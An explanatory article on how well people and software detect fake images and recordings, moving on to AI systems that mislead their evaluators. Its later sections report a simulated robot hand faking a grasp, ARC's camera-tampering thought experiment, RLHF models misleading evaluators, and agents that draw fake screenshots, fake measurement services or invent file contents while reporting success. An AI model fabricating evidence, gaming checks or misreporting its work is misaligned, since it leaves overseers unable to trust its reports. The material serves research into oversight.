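Only 70 of the 2,050 flagged photographs, or about 3.4%, are fake. The company has to investigate a fifth of all its photographs, and 30 of the 100 fakes still pass. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and b for the base rate, the share of flagged items that are fake is

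s · b / (s · b + (1 − c) · (1 − b))

With the same skill, the reviewer would give 75% correct answers in a laboratory test where half the photographs are fake, and 78% of the flags would be right. At the company, someone who accepted every photograph without looking would be right 99% of the time but catch no fakes.

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the share of synthetic images in each test. In Wang's study, 80% of the X-rays were synthetic, and the radiologists were correct only 54.5% of the time. Calling every image synthetic would have been correct 80% of the time. If 1% of the X-rays were synthetic and the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 92% of their answers would be correct. But only about 6% of the X-rays they flagged would be synthetic, and they would miss more than half of the synthetic ones.

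### Differences between a test and a job

Sensitivity and specificity at work will probably differ from those measured in tests, partly because most tests warn participants about fakes. In both studies that began without a warning, *CT-GAN* and Tordjman's, most radiologists did not realise that they were looking at altered or synthetic images. Ivory and colleagues found that participants leaned towards answering "real" even though they knew that some faces and voices were synthetic, and suggest that this tendency is stronger in everyday life, where most people assume that what they see and hear is genuine. Test participants also have no other task, while a radiologist at work is searching for disease and a claims clerk is trying to settle a claim.

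A false alarm has no consequences for a participant in a study, but at work it could lead to a second CT scan for a sick patient or an accusation against an honest customer. Radiologists in the *CT-GAN* study had little confidence in their answers even after the warning, and Mirsky's team suspects that many would not report a scan they doubted.

Fear of false alarms can make a reviewer flag less. Suppose the insurance reviewer now flags only 1% of real photographs but catches only 40% of the fakes. The company then has 139 flagged photographs to investigate, and 29% of them are fake, but 60 fakes pass instead of 30. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a missed fake costs compared with an investigation.

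Laboratory tests can also make detection harder than it is in practice, because they usually remove context such as a patient's symptoms and earlier scans. If a scan shows a large tumour where there was none a week before, a doctor may question it without noticing any flaw in the image. A person who receives a suspicious call can ask questions, or hang up and call back on a known number.

Extra listening time seems to help only if it brings new information. Participants in Barrington's study judged longer recordings slightly more accurately, and the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But replaying short clips did not help people in a study of synthetic speech by Mai and colleagues, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

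### Training reviewers

In the same study, listening to examples of fake voices beforehand improved people's detection by less than 4%. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech, but that the listeners still could not tell it from real speech.

Results for faces are somewhat better. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies and found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but they advise caution about the figure's practical value. Ivory's team also cites research in which training made people more sceptical but no more accurate. Reviewers trained this way would catch more fakes but also reject more real items, which is a poor trade-off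 when fakes are rare.

Training often teaches people to look for particular flaws. Tordjman describes synthetic X-rays as too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unusually symmetrical lungs and very clean fractures. His team has published examples and quizzes to teach these signs. The signs may help people spot images from the generators in the study, but later models may not produce the same flaws, and a forger who edits a real X-ray can keep the natural irregularities in the patient's bones.

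### Automated detectors

Software can check every file without tiring, and it can use patterns too subtle for people to notice. But a detector trained on the output of known generators tends to become less accurate when a new generator leaves different traces. A change of medium can cause the same problem. Mirsky's team tried a method that finds altered regions by looking for breaks in a camera's noise pattern, but the unmodified method did not work on their altered CT scans because the calculation that produces a CT image changes the noise.

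Tordjman's team also asked four general-purpose AI models whether each X-ray was real. On the set with GPT-4o images, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the set with RoentGen images, the models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%. These models were not built to detect forgeries, so a specialised detector might do better. Still, the range shows that a high score for one detector on one generator's images is a poor guide to results with other detectors or generators.

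If 1% of images were fake, only about 5% of the images flagged by a detector with 85% sensitivity and specificity would be fake. A company could use such a detector to decide which images get a closer look, but not to reject them automatically.

Combining people with software does not fully solve the problem. Ivory and colleagues cite early evidence that advice from an algorithm can improve people's judgments, but that people can also rely on it too much. A reviewer who accepts every result from a detector adds no protection when the media comes from a generator unfamiliar to that detector.

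### Signed records of origin

Software can check a record of where a file came from instead of searching the file for signs of forgery. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for such records, which a camera or editing program can attach to an image, recording or video. The record can list the device or software that made the file and any edits since.

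A digital signature protects the record. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check fails unless someone with a trusted key signs the new version.

Digital signatures could have exposed the attack in *CT-GAN*. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky's team hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network and showed that it could intercept and alter the scans. If the scanner had signed each scan before sending it, the radiologist's viewing software could have detected any later change by checking the signature. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, already has a place for signatures, but in 2019 the researchers had not seen any hospital system use them.

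A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. Someone can use a signing camera to photograph a synthetic picture on a screen, and the result will carry a valid record of a real photograph. An attacker who controls a scanner can make it sign a forged scan. A signature also does not prevent a customer from submitting a genuine photograph of someone else's car.

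A missing record is also weak evidence of forgery, because many cameras do not create one and websites may remove it when they process an upload. A company that rejected every photograph without a record would therefore turn away many honest customers.

An AI company can put a hidden watermark in everything its generator makes, so that software can recognise the files later. But Barrington and colleagues point out that if some generators do not add a watermark, scammers will use those.

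## Whether visual evidence can mislead the people who judge AI output

The previous section covered fakes made by people. An AI system can also produce misleading pictures that nobody planned, when its training rewards results that look right to evaluators. A simulated robot hand did this in 2017.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train robots and game-playing programs on tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Their method runs three processes at once:

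1. The policy, a network that controls the robot, tries out movements and shifts towards those with a higher predicted reward.
2. A person watches two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, it assumes that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

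exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The clips in the paper lasted one to two seconds, and hired evaluators took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, also describes a robot that failed to grasp objects as intended. It held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

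This works because a camera flattens depth. A point x to the side of the camera's line of view and z in front of the camera appears in the picture at a position proportional to x/z. An object 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away therefore appears in the same place as a hand 5 cm to the side and 50 cm away, although they are half a metre apart.

An untrained robot moves at random, so a few early clips may show the hand in front of the object. Suppose evaluators prefer such a clip to an obvious miss 90% of the time. The formula then fits their choices if the total reward for the overlapping hand is about 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9). A real grasp that looks the same on screen gets the same reward, because evaluators have no reason to prefer it. But a real grasp is harder to achieve, since the fingers have to reach the right depth and close around the object. The policy is therefore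 likely to find the overlap first, and after that a real grasp offers no further reward.

Training moved the policy towards whatever the evaluators had approved, which doesn't require the robot to represent them or try to deceive them.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because a new clip of the false grasp looks as good as the old ones. Fresh feedback during training does correct some odd behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues found. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to endless rallies, a problem that an evaluator can see.

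OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. They could then tell a false grasp from a real one and reject it, which changed the reward. This fix depended on somebody noticing the trick first. The post gives no figures for how often evaluators accepted false grasps before or after the change. A signed record of origin would not have exposed the trick, because the footage was authentic.

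### A diamond on a camera feed

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more general version of the problem. In its example, developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then use it to find actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions might involve tampering with the cameras.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates this as a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. The model predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond an hour from now. The predicted footage is the same whether the diamond stays in place, a thief takes it and alters the feed, or a thief swaps it for a fake.

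How much the footage proves depends on how likely it would be if the diamond had gone:

odds after seeing the footage = odds before × P(footage | diamond there) / P(footage | diamond gone)

Suppose the owner is 80% sure that the diamond is safe. An untouched camera shows a diamond 99% of the time when the diamond is there and 1% of the time when it is not. A faked feed always looks exactly like footage of a safe diamond.

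| When the diamond has gone, the system fakes the feed | Chance that the diamond is there if the feed shows it |
|---|---|
| Never | 99.7% |
| Half the time | 89% |
| Always | 80% |

In the last row, the owner learns nothing from the footage. A sharper camera would not help, because it would make genuine footage more reliable but would not reduce the chance that the footage is faked.

Choosing actions by how good the footage looks can make misleading footage more likely. If actually guarding a diamond sometimes leaves a shadow in the footage and a faked feed is flawless, a search for the best-looking footage will select the fake. Extra cameras help if the system can tamper with only some of them. But if the search takes every feed into account, it will favour actions that look good on all of them, such as replacing the diamond with a fake.

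ARC aims to train the model to report what it has inferred about events off screen, such as tampering with the camera. When ARC offered prizes for proposals, it called the problem unsolved in the worst case. ARC could describe, for every training strategy it had considered, a model that would answer simple questions wrongly despite having the right information. It added that such cases may or may not arise in practice. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, graphs of how decisions, goals and facts about the world affect one another.

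### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

The robot hand is a single case and the vault is imaginary, so neither shows how often people accept a false result. The closest controlled evidence is about text and code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which applies the approach of Christiano and colleagues to language models.

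One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without being told which version they were seeing. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

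The team trained the question-answering model using either a reward model that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies or one that imitated human judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
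|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

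Evaluators judging programs put no less effort into outputs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Its wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as economic statistics.

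Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training produced much of this effect. The software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to under 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right.

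Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the version in the first row of the table and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the faults and kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

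Evaluators did become worse at judging these models, even while trying as hard as before, and the criticism does not change that finding. It casts much more doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. The faults made the question-answering experiment resemble ARC's vault, because the reward came from a judge that could not check the facts. In the corrected version, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and no one has tested how convincing people would find them.

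### Screenshots drawn by agents

Computer-use agents have produced fabricated pictures as proof of completed work. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 long tasks on a Linux desktop, many of which required screenshots as evidence. The instructions prohibited fake screenshots. An agent that could not take a real one could leave it out and explain why, but would lose some points.

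Some agents wrote code that drew a picture of a program's window instead. Others cropped one screenshot into several images and presented them as different views, or painted a new status badge onto it. The team analysed 2,209 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and 1,735 of them failed. Fabricated pictures of this first kind accounted for 17.6% of the failures, or about 305 runs.

An AI judge that received only the finished files passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of tasks, while one that also examined the record of the agent's actions passed it on 33.3%. Fake screenshots explain only part of the difference, because the second judge also penalised other shortcuts, such as typing expected measurements straight into the results.

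The judge ran on GPT-5.5, though a member of the team spot-checked its verdicts. The study did not show the fabricated screenshots to people, so it doesn't measure how many reviewers would have accepted them. A person might easily notice a crudely drawn window. We can't estimate the acceptance rate from the detection studies in the previous section, because people made or commissioned the fakes in those studies for the tests.

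Real screenshots and web pages can also support false claims, and forgery detection would find nothing wrong with them. In one *WeaveBench* task, Opus 4.7 solved a puzzle game but took its three screenshots after the game window had closed. Two of the files were identical, yet the agent described the screenshots as legitimate in its notes. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent that was supposed to log in to a website but clicked the logout link by mistake. The page then displayed a login link, which the agent cited in its report as a sign that it had logged in.

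Li and colleagues attribute the fabrication to incentives, because an agent loses points for a missing picture but may earn them for a plausible fake. In about 30% of the runs with fabrication or other shortcuts, the agent had first hit a real obstacle, such as a program it could not install. In the rest, the tools were working. They recommend that tests give credit to agents that admit they could not produce something.

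### How a reviewer differs from a study participant

Participants in detection studies have only the picture or recording to judge. Reviewers can often also open the file, run the program or count the stock in the warehouse. Those who make such checks may decide well at work even if people detect fakes poorly in studies.

According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's report is often the only account that a developer reads before accepting its work. In two of the paper's examples, the tests did pass and the service did work, but this did not establish what the report claimed. A report may also influence how a reviewer interprets a picture. Someone who has just read that the login succeeded may glance at a picture of the page, see the word "login" and move on.

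A quick look at the underlying files may not be enough to catch a false report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that could not download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them in the user's folders and reported success. A reviewer who only checked that the file existed would have missed the fabrication.

Reviewers can check less when their time is short. Wen and colleagues' passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read carefully in three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so the questions were within human ability. The study did not measure how much the evaluators would have improved with more time.

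Reviewers also see many outputs from the same system, while a study participant usually sees a small set once. Reviewers could learn that system's typical faults from experience, but only if someone later tells them which outputs they misjudged. A reviewer who never learns which mistakes they accepted may become more confident without becoming more accurate. If developers train the system on the reviewer's approvals, its outputs also change in response to what that reviewer overlooks. The fakes in an ordinary detection study stay the same, so its accuracy figures could overstate how well people would do against such a system.

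### Checking the state instead of a picture

The robot hand would have failed a simple physical test. In a simulator, a program can read the exact positions of the hand and the object and check whether the object rises when the hand does. A real robot could use pressure sensors in its fingers or a second camera at the side.

For office work, a reviewer can inspect the finished file. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of three conferences for each of seven years in a spreadsheet. When the agent reported that it had finished, a separate component checked the spreadsheet before accepting the claim. It found only 8 of the 21 cities and kept the task open until all of them were present.

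A person could catch an error this large by checking a few cells. If 8 of the 21 cells are correct, three cells picked at random will all be correct only about 4% of the time. But if only one cell is wrong, three random cells will include it just 14% of the time. Catching small errors therefore requires checking nearly every cell, which software can do more easily than people.

The choice of test matters too. Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran the programs, but their few simple tests missed faults that the full set, averaging 34 tests per problem, could catch. Timing can matter as much. In *WeaveBench*, Opus 4.7 had to repair a service that kept running out of memory and crashing. The agent raised the memory limit without finding the cause, and the service crashed again within 90 seconds. A screenshot taken in the first minute could have shown it running normally.

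A measurement is independent only if the system under review cannot influence it. Li and colleagues also found agents that set up a fake local service to report the expected figures, or interfered with the measurement software. A test that runs on the agent's own machine can therefore be as unreliable as the agent's screenshot. Reviewers can reduce this risk by copying the finished work to a clean machine and running tests that the agent never had access to.

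Some faults appear only on screen, such as a symbol that displays incorrectly even though the file is valid. *StructAgent* also gives examples in which a screenshot showed that a direct check had relied on outdated information. Reviewers still need screenshots in these cases, but they can open the program and take their own.

If developers add a check that works to the training reward, it can teach the system to do the task properly, but it also rewards any way of passing the check without doing the task, just as the evaluators' approval rewarded the false grasp. If developers keep some measurements out of training, reviewers can use them to notice when this has happened.
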